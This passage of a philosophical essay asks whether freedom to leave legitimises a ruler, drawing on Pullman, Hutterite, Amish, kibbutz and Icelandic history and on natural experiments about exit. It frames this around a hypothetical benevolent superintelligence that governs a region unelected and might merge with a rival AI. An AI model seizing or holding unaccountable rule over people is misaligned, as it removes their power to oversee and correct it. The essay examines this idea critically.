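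No resident owned land or buildings in the town. Churches had to rent rooms from the company, and the only church building stood empty because no denomination could afford it. Residents elected the school board, but all but one of the board's members were officers of Pullman's businesses. The company did nearly everything else that a council would have done. When a senior officer wanted a census, he told a junior officer to take one. Leases allowed the company to evict tenants on ten days' notice without giving a reason.

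Complaining was risky. The town had no newspaper, workers believed that company spies were watching them, and Ely could not find one man who would criticise the place in print under his own name. He got some of his information from shoemakers, apparently using repairs to his wife's boots as a pretext. The company discouraged a group of men from insuring one another against accidents. It also discouraged a woman from founding a charity, because outsiders might conclude that Pullman had poor people.

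Ely called this "benevolent, well wishing feudalism". He noted that residents could avoid the company's power "only by emigration", and he wanted them to elect committees to run the town's affairs, as workers did at a model settlement in Guise, France. He predicted that even well-meaning men would abuse unlimited power "in the hour of temptation and pressure".

For nearly nine years after his visit, the residents' freedom to leave seemed to protect them fairly well. The company needed skilled mechanics who could find work elsewhere, so it matched nearby employers' wages. The United States Strike Commission, which later investigated the town, reported in *Pullman's Palace Car Company* that before June 1893 wages were generally satisfactory and nobody complained about the rents. Robert Taylor's theory of competing towns would predict much the same. Unskilled labourers, who were easier to replace,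 did less well. They earned about $1.30 a day and lived in crowded flats that the company had put where visitors would not see them.

### What the right to quit was worth in 1894

A depression in 1893 led the railways to cancel their orders. According to the United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike*, the company cut wages by an average of 25 per cent between September 1893 and May 1894. It did not cut rents or managers' salaries, and it raised its total dividend from $2.52 million to $2.88 million.

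In the company's defence, Pullman and Wickes testified in *The Strike at Pullman* that it had accepted contracts at a combined loss of about $52,000 to keep men at work, and that its housing returned less than 4 per cent a year. The company treated wages and rents as separate matters, as an unrelated employer and landlord would have. In a statement printed with the United States Strike Commission's report, it insisted that jobs and housing were "in no way tied together".

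If that was true, a worker could have left his landlord without leaving his employer. The commission found the claim "not entirely tenable", because workers expected the company to favour its own tenants when work was short. Pullman's figures showed that only a third of the shop workers were tenants, so living elsewhere was possible. But the figures don't show whether tenants were more likely to keep their jobs in a slump, as the workers feared.

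Leaving the company altogether had become much harder, because the depression had also left other car manufacturers short of orders. In Ana's arithmetic, the value of staying and the value of leaving both fell. The right to leave protects people from a ruler who treats them worse than others would, so it did little for Pullman's workers when other employers were cutting back too.

Pullman's workers went on strike on 11 May 1894. The company closed its works until August and refused arbitration. A railway boycott in support of the strikers spread across the country, and federal troops helped break it. The United States Strike Commission's *The American Railway Union* states that a Pullman worker could "work or quit on the terms offered" and had no rights beyond that. The company now required anyone who wanted a job to give up union membership.

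History Matters' *Broken Spirits* reproduces an August letter in which former strikers told the governor of Illinois, John Altgeld, that the company had refused them work and that they had "no means of leaving this vicinity". Altgeld went from house to house and found that about 1,600 of the old employees had not got their jobs back. The relief committee had just given each family two pounds of oatmeal and two of cornmeal, and had nothing left. He asked Pullman to cancel the rent until October, share out the available work, and help people who wanted to move elsewhere. Pullman refused. These families were free to leave but could not pay the fare.

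To give workers more of a voice, the commission urged employers to recognise unions, explain wage cuts and consult the workforce before a dispute became a strike, according to Teaching American History's *Report on the Chicago Strike*. Unlike the right to quit, these measures would have helped a man who wanted to keep both his job and his home.

The state's attorney general also sued the company for exceeding its charter, which allowed it to make railway cars. He won on appeal in 1898, with three judges dissenting (Supreme Court of Illinois, *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co.*). The company argued that it had needed to build a town because skilled men would not come to an empty prairie, but the majority thought private builders and shopkeepers would have followed the factory. The judges in the majority accepted that the company might have meant well, but still held that its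 ownership of an entire town was against public policy. The company began selling the houses in 1907 (Newberry Library, 2021).

The ruling was about what a corporation may own, so it doesn't settle who has a right to rule. But the majority objected to a private company controlling streets and schools that they thought belonged under public authority, however well the company ran them, and they did not treat the tenants' freedom to leave as an answer to that objection.

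### Leaving with nothing

Pullman's workers could at least save. In July 1893 about 2,400 employees had money in the town's bank, with an average balance of $240, or nearly five months' pay. Hutterites have no personal savings. They are Anabaptist Christians who farm in colonies, mostly on the prairies of Canada and the northern United States, and own everything in common because they believe the first Christians did. Members work without wages, and the colony feeds, houses and looks after them until they die.

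Several members of a colony in Manitoba began to follow another church in the 1960s. The colony expelled them, and they sued for a share of its assets. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were entitled to nothing. The majority relied on the colony's articles of association, under which all property belonged to the colony and a member who left or was expelled had no claim to it. The majority also thought that the colony's farming could not be separated from its religion, so someone who had left the church could not remain a partner in the farm. Chief Justice Cartwright reasoned that people do not lose their religious freedom by agreeing to give up property if they leave a church.

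Justice Pigeon dissented. He held that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that the colony's rules made this almost impossible for anyone born there. Someone who changed his mind at forty would have to start again with no money, house or other property after decades of work. Pigeon also thought that the colony was largely a farming business, and that a church's power to choose its own members did not entitle it to keep a business partner's share.

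The majority's argument depends on how freely the members had agreed. They had grown up in the colony, and if they had refused to join as young adults, they would also have left with nothing. But the colony could reasonably worry that if everyone who left could claim an equal share, a few departures might force it to sell land that the remaining families needed. Those families had also relied on the agreement. A payment based on years worked, large enough to rent a house and train for a job, would have answered Pigeon's objection without breaking up the farm. Robert Nozick's clause compensating dissatisfied members is similar.

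In a later case, *The Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v Hofer* (1992), another Manitoba colony had expelled four men who did not want to leave, and it asked the courts to order them off its land. The Supreme Court of Canada explained that colonies traditionally punish members by shunning, which can range from making a person eat and worship alone to avoiding him completely. A member who refuses the punishment is considered to have removed himself from the church. The colony therefore treated a refusal to eat alone as a decision to leave, much as Locke treated travelling on a highway as consent to government.

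The court would not enforce the expulsions because the colony had not given the men proper notice. Canadian judges gave members some protection against unfair removal, but none against leaving poor. Ana might also need protection against unfair removal, because a free car to the border is much less attractive if the AI can treat her conduct as a request to leave.

### A year or more to choose

The Amish, another Anabaptist group, let families own their farms, and they ask each young person whether he or she wants to join the church. According to Mazie's *Consenting Adults?* (2005), Amish children are released from the church's rules at sixteen and begin rumspringa, or "running around", which lasts a year or more. They may try cars, electricity, alcohol and rock music before deciding whether to be baptised. Adapting Locke, Mazie writes that a child is born a member of no church and can become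 a member only by express consent.

This meets several of A. John Simmons's conditions for consent. The young person knows that the church is asking a question, has time to think, and can say no. Ana and her neighbours have never been asked for their consent in this way.

Erraticus' *How to Keep Jews Jewish by Being More Like the Amish* (2016), a web essay, puts the share of young Amish who join the church at more than 80 per cent, and above 90 per cent in some communities. It attributes this to the strength of a bond that people choose for themselves. That may be part of the reason, but we would also expect a high rate if refusing were very hard.

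Amish children usually leave school at about fourteen, which the United States Supreme Court allowed in 1972. A seventeen-year-old on rumspringa may therefore have no high-school diploma, and most of the people she knows will be Amish. She can spend a year going to parties and still not know whether she could become a nurse. She also has to choose before she is likely to have serious doubts. Communities generally shun people who leave after baptism, but not those who never joined, so leaving is easiest before baptism, when she knows least about what she would be giving up.

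Mazie concludes that the option to leave is "deeply flawed" as a test of whether a liberal state should accommodate a group. In Mazie's view, liberals who don't want the state to interfere with such groups underestimate what a meaningful right of exit requires, and those who want to promote autonomy underestimate how far the state would have to intervene to provide one. If the state required ten more years of secular schooling, for example, it might make young people's choice freer by destroying the way of life they were choosing.

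*Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* suggests a more limited approach, which would keep a narrow right of exit, add "entrance paths" into the wider society, and aim these policies at adults rather than children. Evening classes, a route to a diploma and a cheap room in town would help someone who changed her mind at thirty, but only if she had learned that such things existed, so some teaching about the outside world is still necessary.

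Baptism after rumspringa seems to give an Amish church real authority over its adult members, at least in religious matters. The consent is weaker than it looks from the numbers, but it is more than most governments receive. An AI could copy the practice by paying for every eighteen-year-old to spend a year abroad and then asking for a yes or no. But Ana's son would have to leave the region if he said no, whereas a young man who declines Amish baptism can rent a farm down the road and eat with his parents on Sundays, because the church does not govern the county.

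### Kibbutzim: able members could leave and everyone could vote

A kibbutz is an Israeli community that traditionally owned its property in common and divided its income equally. Its members governed it through a general assembly, where each had one vote. A member who disliked a decision could argue against it, try to outvote its supporters, or leave.

Equal division gives the most productive members the most reason to leave. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2008) tested this with new data on kibbutzim and a financial crisis in the late 1980s that hurt some of them much more than others. It found that productive members were the most likely to leave and that a kibbutz's wealth kept people in. *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, which followed individuals in and out of kibbutzim, found that leavers had more education than stayers. People who joined had been earning less than people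 who did not. Kibbutzim protected themselves by putting applicants through long trial periods.

A kibbutz's shared wealth kept members from leaving because they could not take any of it with them. As Ran Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine, "you can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool". Suppose, to use invented figures, that an engineer receives an income worth 70 on the kibbutz and enjoys common property worth another 30 to her. If she could earn 90 in Tel Aviv, she would still be better off staying.

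| Situation | Staying is worth | Leaving is worth | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy kibbutz, leavers take nothing | 70 + 30 = 100 | 90 | Stays |
| Wealthy kibbutz, leavers can cash in their share | 70 + 30 = 100 | 90 + 30 = 120 | Leaves |
| After a crisis, common property worth only 10 | 70 + 10 = 80 | 90 | Leaves |

The pool makes life on the kibbutz better, as a pay rise does, and a member who stays to enjoy it has no grounds for complaint. In the first row, however, she stays only because the kibbutz would keep her share if she left, and the Hutterite rule has the same effect. The financial crisis was a useful test because it reduced the value of what members would lose by leaving, as the last row shows. *The Limits of Equality* found that richer kibbutzim lost fewer people and kept their incomes more equal.

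After the crisis many kibbutzim gave up full equality. They began to vary pay with members' work, which gave able people a reason to stay, but usually kept some common support for the old and the sick. A review of *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, Abramitzky's later book, cautions that his data on leavers cover only 1983 to 1995. The kibbutz movement is much older, and in its early decades ideology probably did more to keep members from leaving.

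These reforms help separate the effects of exit from those of voice. Departures put pressure on every kibbutz to pay its engineers more, whether or not the other members liked it. But the members could decide together how much more, and what would happen to people who had worked in the laundry for thirty years. A sixty-year-old laundry worker could not credibly threaten to leave for Tel Aviv, but she could vote, and so could everyone else who might need the same help. Abramitzky measured departures and pay rather than debates in the assembly, so we can't tell from his figures how much those votes achieved. Even so, unlike Pullman's labourers, elderly members had a say in what their community owed to people no other employer wanted.

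The kibbutz rule that leavers take nothing makes it as hard to leave as the Hutterite rule does, but kibbutz members can vote to change it.

### Changing ruler without moving house

For about three centuries, a farmer in Iceland could leave his chieftain without moving, unlike Pullman's tenants, the Hutterites and the kibbutz members. The country had no king, and in about 930 the Icelanders set up a system of government with roughly thirty-six chieftaincies, by Byock's count. In *Viking Age Iceland*, Byock (2023) explains that the bond between a chieftain and his follower was a voluntary public contract that did not depend on where either lived. Two neighbours could follow different chieftains, and either could switch to a third.

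A chieftain held local assemblies, set prices for imported goods and supported his followers in lawsuits and feuds. He had little legal power to make them do anything, but he needed them because a chieftain with few followers had little influence in disputes. If he refused to help one man, the others would wonder whether he would help them. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Wealth & Power in Medieval Iceland*, he could also lose followers by charging high fees.

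The Icelandic system is about the closest historical example of Taylor's market of key-keepers. Farmers could leave a chieftain at almost no cost, the next one offered much the same service, and a chieftain lost something valuable when they left. Hume's objection that a peasant cannot afford to emigrate would not apply to an Icelandic farmer.

It would apply to some of the people who worked for him. The head of a household chose its chieftain, while his wife, labourers and slaves had no separate choice. The farmer himself could change chieftains, but the law required him to have one if he wanted a say in legal matters. In that respect he was like the nineteenth-century worker who could leave any boss but had to find another.

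The arrangement lasted only as long as there were enough chieftains to choose from. People could inherit, buy or give away a chieftaincy, and successful families collected them. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Medieval Icelandic Government*, power stayed dispersed while farmers could switch chieftains, until small groups gained more of it in the thirteenth century. By then about half a dozen families held most of the chieftaincies and had turned many of them into territories. A farmer whose whole district belonged to one family had nobody nearby to switch to. The great families fought one another for decades, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler.

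The families made the farmers' right to leave nearly useless by buying or absorbing the alternatives, so they did not have to forbid anyone to leave. A ruler therefore cannot guarantee a useful right of exit on its own, because the right also depends on whether other rulers exist and stay independent. If Ana's AI merged with the AI across the border, she could lose her alternative overnight, even if both had been entirely kind to her.

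An Icelandic arrangement, with a dozen AIs offering to govern people in the same territory, would work well for schools, medical care and perhaps the settlement of contracts. It would not protect Ana's orchard from the reservoir. She could subscribe, without moving, to an AI that promised not to flood her land, but the water would cover it whichever AI she chose. Her AI and the one that favored the dam would need a common court, as followers of rival Icelandic chieftains did, and she could not leave the court's authority by changing her subscription. Somebody would also have to stop the AIs from merging or quietly agreeing to offer everyone the same terms.

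### Which of them had a right to rule?

The five questions about leaving have quite different answers in these communities.

| Question | Pullman | Hutterites and Amish | Kibbutzim | Iceland before about 1200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May people leave? | Yes | Yes, and the church may expel them | Yes | Yes, if they head a household |
| What does leaving cost? | Often a job and a home together | All common property for Hutterites, and close ties for baptised Amish | A house and a share of the common wealth | Very little |
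| Is there anywhere to go? | Chicago in good years, but few jobs in 1894 | The surrounding country, with little schooling to use there | Israeli towns, especially for educated members | Another chieftain |
| Do people know what is there? | Yes | Only partly | Largely | Yes |
| Can they take others with them? | Their families, if they can pay the fares | Often not, because relatives stay in the church | Their households, but not their friends | Their whole households |

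Early Icelandic chieftains had the strongest claim to legitimacy based on freedom to leave, at least over the farmers who chose them. But their authority was easier to justify because they claimed very little of it. They could not, for example, order a man to give up a field.

Kibbutzim also look legitimate, both because the founders and later applicants joined as adults and because people who grew up there could vote on the rules in the assembly. If a kibbutz had abolished its assembly, its officers would not have had the same right to govern an elderly laundry worker just because the worker was free to move to Tel Aviv. An Amish church has a fair claim to direct the religious lives of adults who chose baptism. The Hutterites have the same claim over worship, but a much weaker claim to keep everything a person has earned in forty years.

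Pullman's tenants agreed to pay rent, which gave the company a landlord's rights but not a right to govern them. The town offered far better services than any medieval chieftain did, and its residents, like Icelandic farmers, knew their alternatives. But they could not change their ruler without moving, and they had no vote on what the company did.

Ana's region resembles Pullman more than the others. It is comfortable and well run, and a single unelected authority makes the decisions. A defender of the AI could say that Pullman went wrong because its owner had a business to protect, whereas a superintelligence would not need to cut anyone's wages in a depression. That difference is real, but Pullman's residents had years of good housing and steady pay before 1893, and they could learn very little from those years about what the company would do once its interests conflicted with theirs.

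## Natural experiments: what changes when leaving becomes easier or harder

Pullman's company lost orders in the depression of 1893, which also made jobs elsewhere scarce. So nobody can say how much of the wage cut came from the lost orders and how much from the workers having nowhere better to go.

A natural experiment can separate such causes, because a change in law or circumstance makes leaving easier or harder for some people but not for others much like them. Researchers compare the changes in how each group is treated. If nothing else set the groups apart, the difference between those changes is the effect of making it easier or harder to leave.

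Economists have studied what changes when leaving becomes easier or harder for migrant workers, married couples, sharecroppers and people in rural Sweden. None of them lived under a ruler like Ana's, but the studies can show whether people are treated better when they can leave more easily.

### A raise for workers who stayed

Until 2011, a migrant worker in the United Arab Emirates whose contract had run out could join another firm only if his old employer signed a No-Objection Certificate. Without it, he had to renew his contract or leave the country for at least six months. Some employers reportedly charged a large fee for the signature. In January 2011 the government abolished the requirement for workers whose contracts had ended.

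The law already allowed these workers to quit and go home. The reform let them leave an employer without leaving the country, much as an Icelandic farmer could leave a chieftain without leaving his farm.

Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015), in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, studied the payroll records of 427,265 workers, who typically earned about $300 a month. Contracts usually lasted three years, so a worker whose contract ended in 2011 had signed it in 2008, before anyone was seriously discussing the reform. Before the reform, workers' pay did not rise when their contracts ended, but afterwards the end of a contract raised real monthly pay by about 11 per cent over the next three months.

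The share of workers changing employer in a given month at the end of a contract more than doubled but stayed below 1 per cent, and fewer people left the country. The 97 per cent of workers who never changed employer got nearly the same raise as everyone else. Employers had to pay more because their workers could now go to a competitor, and one employer complained to a newspaper that "now we will lose this control".

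Naidu and colleagues also estimated how much of a worker's value the employer had been keeping. Suppose that raising pay by 1 per cent makes ε per cent more workers stay. An employer that has to pay similar workers the same wage makes the most profit by paying each of them

ε / (1 + ε) × what one more worker adds to the firm's income.

If workers can hardly leave, ε is small and so is their share of what they add. The study estimated that ε rose from about 1.27 before the reform to about 2.7 afterwards, which means workers' share rose from 56 to 73 per cent. These shares are less certain than the raise itself because they depend on a simplified model and a rough measure of how many firms were competing for each worker.

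The size of the raise is uncertain because workers who left the country disappeared from the records. Different assumptions about what they would have earned put it anywhere between 3 and 18 per cent. The government also shortened new contracts from three years to two, so mobility was not the only thing that changed. The records don't include hours worked, but the study's estimates suggest that people were not working longer.

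The reform seems to have hurt workers who had not yet arrived. Firms with more contracts expiring after the reform recruited fewer workers from abroad and paid them less, though these results varied more with the method. The published version, *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang 2016), reports the same split between workers already in the country and newcomers. If a community can no longer keep its members, it may become choosier about admitting new ones, as the kibbutzim did with their trial periods. A rule that makes it easier to leave Ana's region might therefore make other places less willing to accept the people who leave, if those places had to follow the same rule.

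### Marriages that people could end alone

Before the 1970s, most American states granted a divorce only if both spouses agreed or one proved that the other had committed a serious wrong, such as adultery or abuse. A wife who left without a divorce could not remarry and had no claim to a share of the couple's property. During the 1970s and 1980s, many states introduced unilateral divorce, which lets either spouse end the marriage without the other's consent.

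Economists disagreed about whether changing divorce law would affect couples who stayed together. On one theory, spouses bargain by threatening to make life at home unpleasant, for instance by sleeping on the couch, and divorce law has no effect on that threat. On another, each spouse's bargaining power depends on the life he or she could have after leaving. Susan Moller Okin assumed something like the second theory when she argued that leaders of patriarchal groups could ignore women who had nowhere else to go.

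Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), tested this by comparing 36 states and the District of Columbia, which changed their laws at different times, with 14 states that either already had unilateral divorce or never adopted it. They used death certificates from 1964 to 1996 to estimate how suicide rates changed after each reform:

| Years after the reform | Women's suicide rate | Men's suicide rate |
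|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | −1.4% | +0.5% |
| 5–6 | −2.0% | −0.2% |
| 9–10 | −8.5% | −3.9% |
| 13–14 | −11.1% | −3.6% |
| 19 or more | −16.4% | −4.3% |

Women's suicide rate fell by an average of about 8 per cent over twenty years, from roughly 54 per million a year. The fall occurred mainly among women aged 25 to 65, as one would expect if marriage played a part. The combined figures for men show no clear change.

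To measure domestic violence, Stevenson and Wolfers used two national surveys that asked couples how they settled conflicts, one of 2,102 households in 1976 and one of 3,874 in 1985. The share of wives whose husbands had been violent towards them in the past year fell by 1.7 percentage points in the states that had changed their laws and rose by 2.5 points in the others. The difference, about 4.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures, is roughly a third of the usual rate. Severe violence by wives against husbands also fell.

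Some of these women were safer because they had left. But divorce rates rose only slightly after the reforms and the rise faded within a decade, while the fall in suicide kept growing. More than one couple in ten reported some violence, so the few extra divorces could not explain the whole decline in violence. Stevenson and Wolfers conclude that many abusive spouses changed their behaviour because their partners could now leave, and that people may also have chosen their partners more carefully.

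The violence figures are weaker evidence than the suicide figures. Thirty-one states had already changed their laws by the first survey, so there is no good data on violence before the reform. The surveys also covered only couples living together, so violence would appear to fall if violent couples separated. Even the suicide result is too imprecise to rule out no effect when the analysis allows each state its own long-term trend.

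The evidence on murder is less clear still. The number of women killed by their partners fell by about 10 per cent, but Stevenson and Wolfers warn that the fall may have begun before the laws changed. The economist Thomas Dee studied a shorter period, 1968 to 1978, and found a large increase in the number of husbands killed by their wives. Stevenson and Wolfers say the results differ mainly because of the years covered, the definition of a partner and the statistical method, and they draw no firm conclusion about men. Using a legal right to leave can be dangerous, and an average improvement doesn't show that every marriage became safer.

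### Raising the price of a better offer

States in the American South, by contrast, made it harder to leave. Alongside the taxes on recruiters, they fined planters for "enticement", which meant hiring a worker still under contract to somebody else. In 1911 a Black worker named John Bridges quit a job near Wake Forest, North Carolina, after a dispute over wages. His old employer followed him from job to job, threatening to take each new employer to court.

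*Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (Naidu 2010) compares states and years with higher and lower fines for enticement, which meant hiring away workers under contract to another employer, between 1875 and 1930. These fines are easier to study than most of the laws that kept Black workers in place, which sheriffs enforced as they pleased. Enticement cases were disputes between white landowners, and the defendant could usually afford to pay, so the size of the fine was more likely to matter.

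Using the work histories of 172 Black tenants in one Arkansas county, Naidu estimated that doubling the fine from its average of $126 would have reduced a sharecropper's chance of moving in a given year from 17 to 12 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a 12 per cent fall in the chance of moving for a 10 per cent rise in the fine, but the Arkansas estimates imply a fall of about 3 per cent.

Farm workers ranked their positions on a ladder, from wage labourer to sharecropper to fixed-rent tenant to owner. Where fines were higher, fewer sharecroppers made moves that took them up the ladder, but this result disappears when the analysis allows for separate trends on each rung.

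Across the Southern states, a 10 per cent higher fine was associated with about 0.1 per cent lower daily farm wages. The effect is tiny, but the fines did not directly apply to most day labourers, who had no long contract. They probably earned less because sharecropping had become a worse alternative. Sharecroppers may have lost more, but the wage data don't cover them. Pay also rose less with age for Black farm workers who had spent more of their lives under high fines.

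The Arkansas evidence comes from a single county where the fine changed only twice. The wage evidence covers far more places, but legislatures did not set fines at random. Planters might have demanded higher fines when something else was also affecting wages. Naidu checked the most obvious possibilities, such as cotton prices and the laws that took the vote from Black citizens, and still found the same result.

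### What happened to the people who left

These studies contain surprisingly little direct evidence that easier exit helps the people who leave. Emirati payroll records don't cover workers after they go home, and the American violence surveys left out women who had separated. The best evidence comes from Arkansas sharecroppers' moves into better positions, which show that an obstacle to leaving can keep people from advancing.

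The Mississippi flood of 1927 pushed far more people out. Levees broke in 145 places and water covered 26,000 square miles. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compares flooded and unflooded land across 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. Between 1920 and 1930 the Black share of the population fell by 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it had not recovered by 1970. Linked census records show that Black residents of flooded counties were about 14 percentage points more likely to leave their county during the decade, with no clear increase among White residents.

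The flood made it easier to leave, since people had already lost their homes and there was less cotton to pick. The Black newspaper *The Chicago Defender* was also listing jobs in the North. The flood also destroyed a reason to stay. Some planters had kept their workers partly by protecting them from white violence, and LeRoy Percy, a powerful Mississippi planter, had opposed the Ku Klux Klan. After the flood, his son Will ran a Red Cross camp where Black refugees had to work without pay and wear labourers' tags to get food. When a white policeman killed a Black man there, Will Percy told a Black congregation that their own laziness was to blame.

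The Percys' workers had good reason to think the family was better than most. Like Pullman's tenants, they learned the limits of their employer's kindness only when their employer badly needed them to stay.

Because the flood changed so much at once, Hornbeck and Naidu can't say how much of the exodus came from cheaper travel, lost trust or the example of neighbours who had already left. They could link only about a quarter of the people in the two censuses, and mistaken matches make migration look more common than it was. Families who crowded onto trains to Chicago presumably expected something better, but the figures show only where people went, not how well they lived when they arrived.

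### Did departures strengthen voice?

About 1.3 million people emigrated from Sweden between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States, out of a population roughly four times that size. By Hirschman's account, this could have removed the people most likely to push for reform or given those who stayed more bargaining power.

Karadja and Prawitz (2019), in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, argue for the second. A badly run district might produce both emigrants and angry voters, so they could not just compare places with more and less emigration. Instead, they used the unusual frosts of 1864 to 1867, which ruined harvests and started the first great wave of departures. Frost should have led to more emigration near either of the two main ports, where people could reach a ship more cheaply. They therefore measured how much larger the effect of frost was near a port than farther away, controlling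 separately for frost and for distance to a port.

The first emigrants made it easier for others to follow by writing home and sending prepaid tickets, which at times half of all travellers used. So a few bad springs in the 1860s increased emigration for decades. In municipalities that lost more people as a result, more of those who stayed joined unions or the Social Democratic Party, took part in the general strike of 1909 and voted for the left.

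An earlier version of the paper, Karadja and Prawitz (2016), also reports that these municipalities spent more per person on welfare even before democratic reform in 1919. Before the reform, rich residents could have up to 40 votes each in local elections, so poor voters are unlikely to have secured this spending by voting. The local elite seems to have made concessions. The same happened nationally when landowners complained about losing workers. A government commission produced 21 volumes on how to stop emigration, and in 1913 it recommended improving life for ordinary Swedes instead of restricting their departure.

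The effect seems to have come more from bargaining power than from American ideas in the emigrants' letters. Karadja and Prawitz found no similar growth in free churches or temperance lodges, two movements with strong American influences.

Not all economists accept that emigration had any effect. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, a comment on the study, Pettersson-Lidbom (2020) objected that the study's data omit about 30 per cent of Swedish emigrants. Karadja and Prawitz (2020) replied in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"* that their own tests showed no bias from this omission and that their findings held under different ways of allowing for frost and region. In a revised comment, Pettersson-Lidbom (2022) added that the study ignores movement within Sweden and that the combination of frost and distance predicts emigration too weakly to be useful.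 He concluded that correcting any one of the problems he identifies eliminates the relationship between emigration and politics.

The reply came before the revised comment, so it doesn't settle the later objections. If frost and distance hardly predict emigration, the method can't identify the effects of emigration. For now, the Swedish case shows that unions grew and elites made concessions during mass emigration, but not that emigration caused either.

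The evidence on voice is therefore much thinner than the evidence on treatment. The Emirati and divorce studies show that stronger parties behaved better, but not whether anyone complained more or got a say in decisions. A worker can receive an 11 per cent raise because his employer fears losing him, even if he never said anything.

### When the stronger side has something to lose

The employers, planters and spouses in these studies, like Sweden's landowners, all stood to lose something if people left, but a superintelligence that needs nobody would not. In the Emirates, easier exit raised the share that workers received of what they added to the firm. Ana adds nothing to what such a ruler produces, so a larger share would still give her nothing.

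The stronger party can also respond to departures by reducing its need for workers. After the 1927 flood, planters in flooded counties tried hard to bring their workers back. When that failed, they invested in machinery, and by 1940 they had substantially more of it than planters in similar counties that hadn't flooded. Hornbeck and Naidu tracked population, equipment and land values rather than the pay of Black workers who remained, so their main results don't show whether those workers gained. But a planter with enough tractors has less reason to offer concessions like the school that planters in Bolivar County had promised in response to earlier departures.

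A defender of Ana's ruler could object that it starts out benevolent, so it would treat people well without the threat of their leaving. If so, we can learn little from these studies about its everyday treatment of people, because there would be no underpayment or violence for easier exit to reduce. The results would matter more if its benevolence failed, but the threat of leaving might still not restrain it if it had no need of its people.

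The stronger party in these studies also did not choose how hard it would be to leave. State legislatures changed the divorce laws even if husbands objected, and the Emirati government overrode the employers. Swedes could emigrate because the United States admitted them, and the great emigration ended in the 1920s when the United States introduced quotas. Ana's ruler itself decides how hard it is for her to leave, so none of these studies tests her situation.

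Natural experiments could not establish a right to rule even if their estimates were perfect, because wages, injuries and deaths measure how people were treated. Suppose a husband stopped hitting his wife in 1975 because a new law allowed her to leave, and she stayed with him for another thirty years. The law helped her greatly, but neither the law nor her decision to stay gave him authority over her.

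## Do people stay because they agree? Experiments, surveys and today's AI services

A wife may stay with her husband for thirty years out of love, habit, fear or lack of money, and an outsider who knows only that she stayed can't tell which. The argument from consent has the same problem with a whole population. If one resident in 200 leaves Ana's region each year, and the AI's defenders conclude that everyone else must agree to its rule, they are inferring why people stayed from the fact that they stayed.

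How much that figure proves depends on what people would do if they did *not* agree:

strength of the evidence = share of agreeing people who stay ÷ share of objecting people who stay.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 99 per cent of people who accept the AI's authority stay. If moving is so hard that 97 per cent of objectors stay too, people who accept are only 1.02 times as likely to stay as people who object. Someone who thought a resident equally likely to accept or object should then raise the chance that he accepts from 50 per cent to about 50.5 after learning that he stayed. If only 20 per cent of objectors would stay, the ratio is about 5, and the chance rises to 83 per cent.

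So the defenders need to know how many objectors stay, and why. Nobody can measure this in an imaginary region, but researchers have studied people who stay in groups, accept decisions and keep using services for reasons other than agreement.

### Changing communities every round

Laboratory experiments can let people leave a group without penalty. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 people play a 30-round game in seven groups of twelve. At the start of each round, every player chose which of two communities to join.

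In both communities, each player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members, including those who had put in nothing. In a community of twelve, a token in the fund returned 1.6 ÷ 12, or about 0.13 tokens, to the player who gave it. Each player therefore earned most by keeping all her tokens and taking a share of what the others put in.

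Every player then received another 20 tokens. In one community, members could spend these to reward or punish one another, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. In the other community, members could do neither. If all the members contributed everything and nobody punished anyone, each would earn 20 × 1.6 + 20 = 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

In the first round, only 37 per cent of players chose the community with punishment, and they earned less than the others. By the last round, 93 per cent had chosen it, and they were earning about 51 tokens each, compared with 42 in the other community.

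*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The result passed all the study's tests in five cities. In Oxford only 64 per cent of players ended up in the community with punishment, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more. More than half the players in every city chose this community from the first round, so the early reluctance did not reappear.

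This setting is about as favourable as anyone could design for inferring agreement from staying. Players could move every round free of charge, and they saw the average results of both communities before choosing. Most of them plainly preferred the community with punishment.

But a player who objected to punishment on principle would have had to give up nearly a fifth of her income to avoid it. Only six of the 84 original players, fewer than one per group, chose the punishment-free community in the last round, and a player alone there had nobody to cooperate with. Some of those who moved late may have followed the others without changing their minds about punishment.

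The players in this game also had no ruler. Every member could punish every other member, so the players accepted a power that they also held. The experiment shows that people will move to a place with enforced rules when the rules make them better off, but not that they would do so if only one player could punish. Lo Iacono and colleagues suggest that future experiments should include a central authority.

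### What people pay to decide for themselves

Ana's neighbours might stay and still dislike having no say. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found a way to measure how much people care about making a decision themselves, apart from what they expect to gain by it.

They first gave a player control over a joint project. She could choose the project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to a partner. More effort cost more but made the project more likely to succeed. Before knowing how hard her partner would work, she stated the minimum effort she would require from the partner to hand over control. At exactly that level, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her.

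Later the player priced two lotteries, neither of which involved any decision. One had the same odds and prizes as keeping control, and the other had the same odds and prizes as handing it over at the level she had named. A player who cared only about money would have priced them equally, but on average people valued the second about 17 per cent more, which means they had been turning down better prospects to keep the decision.

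Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) confirmed the result closely in a replication, and found that teams valued control about as much as individuals did.

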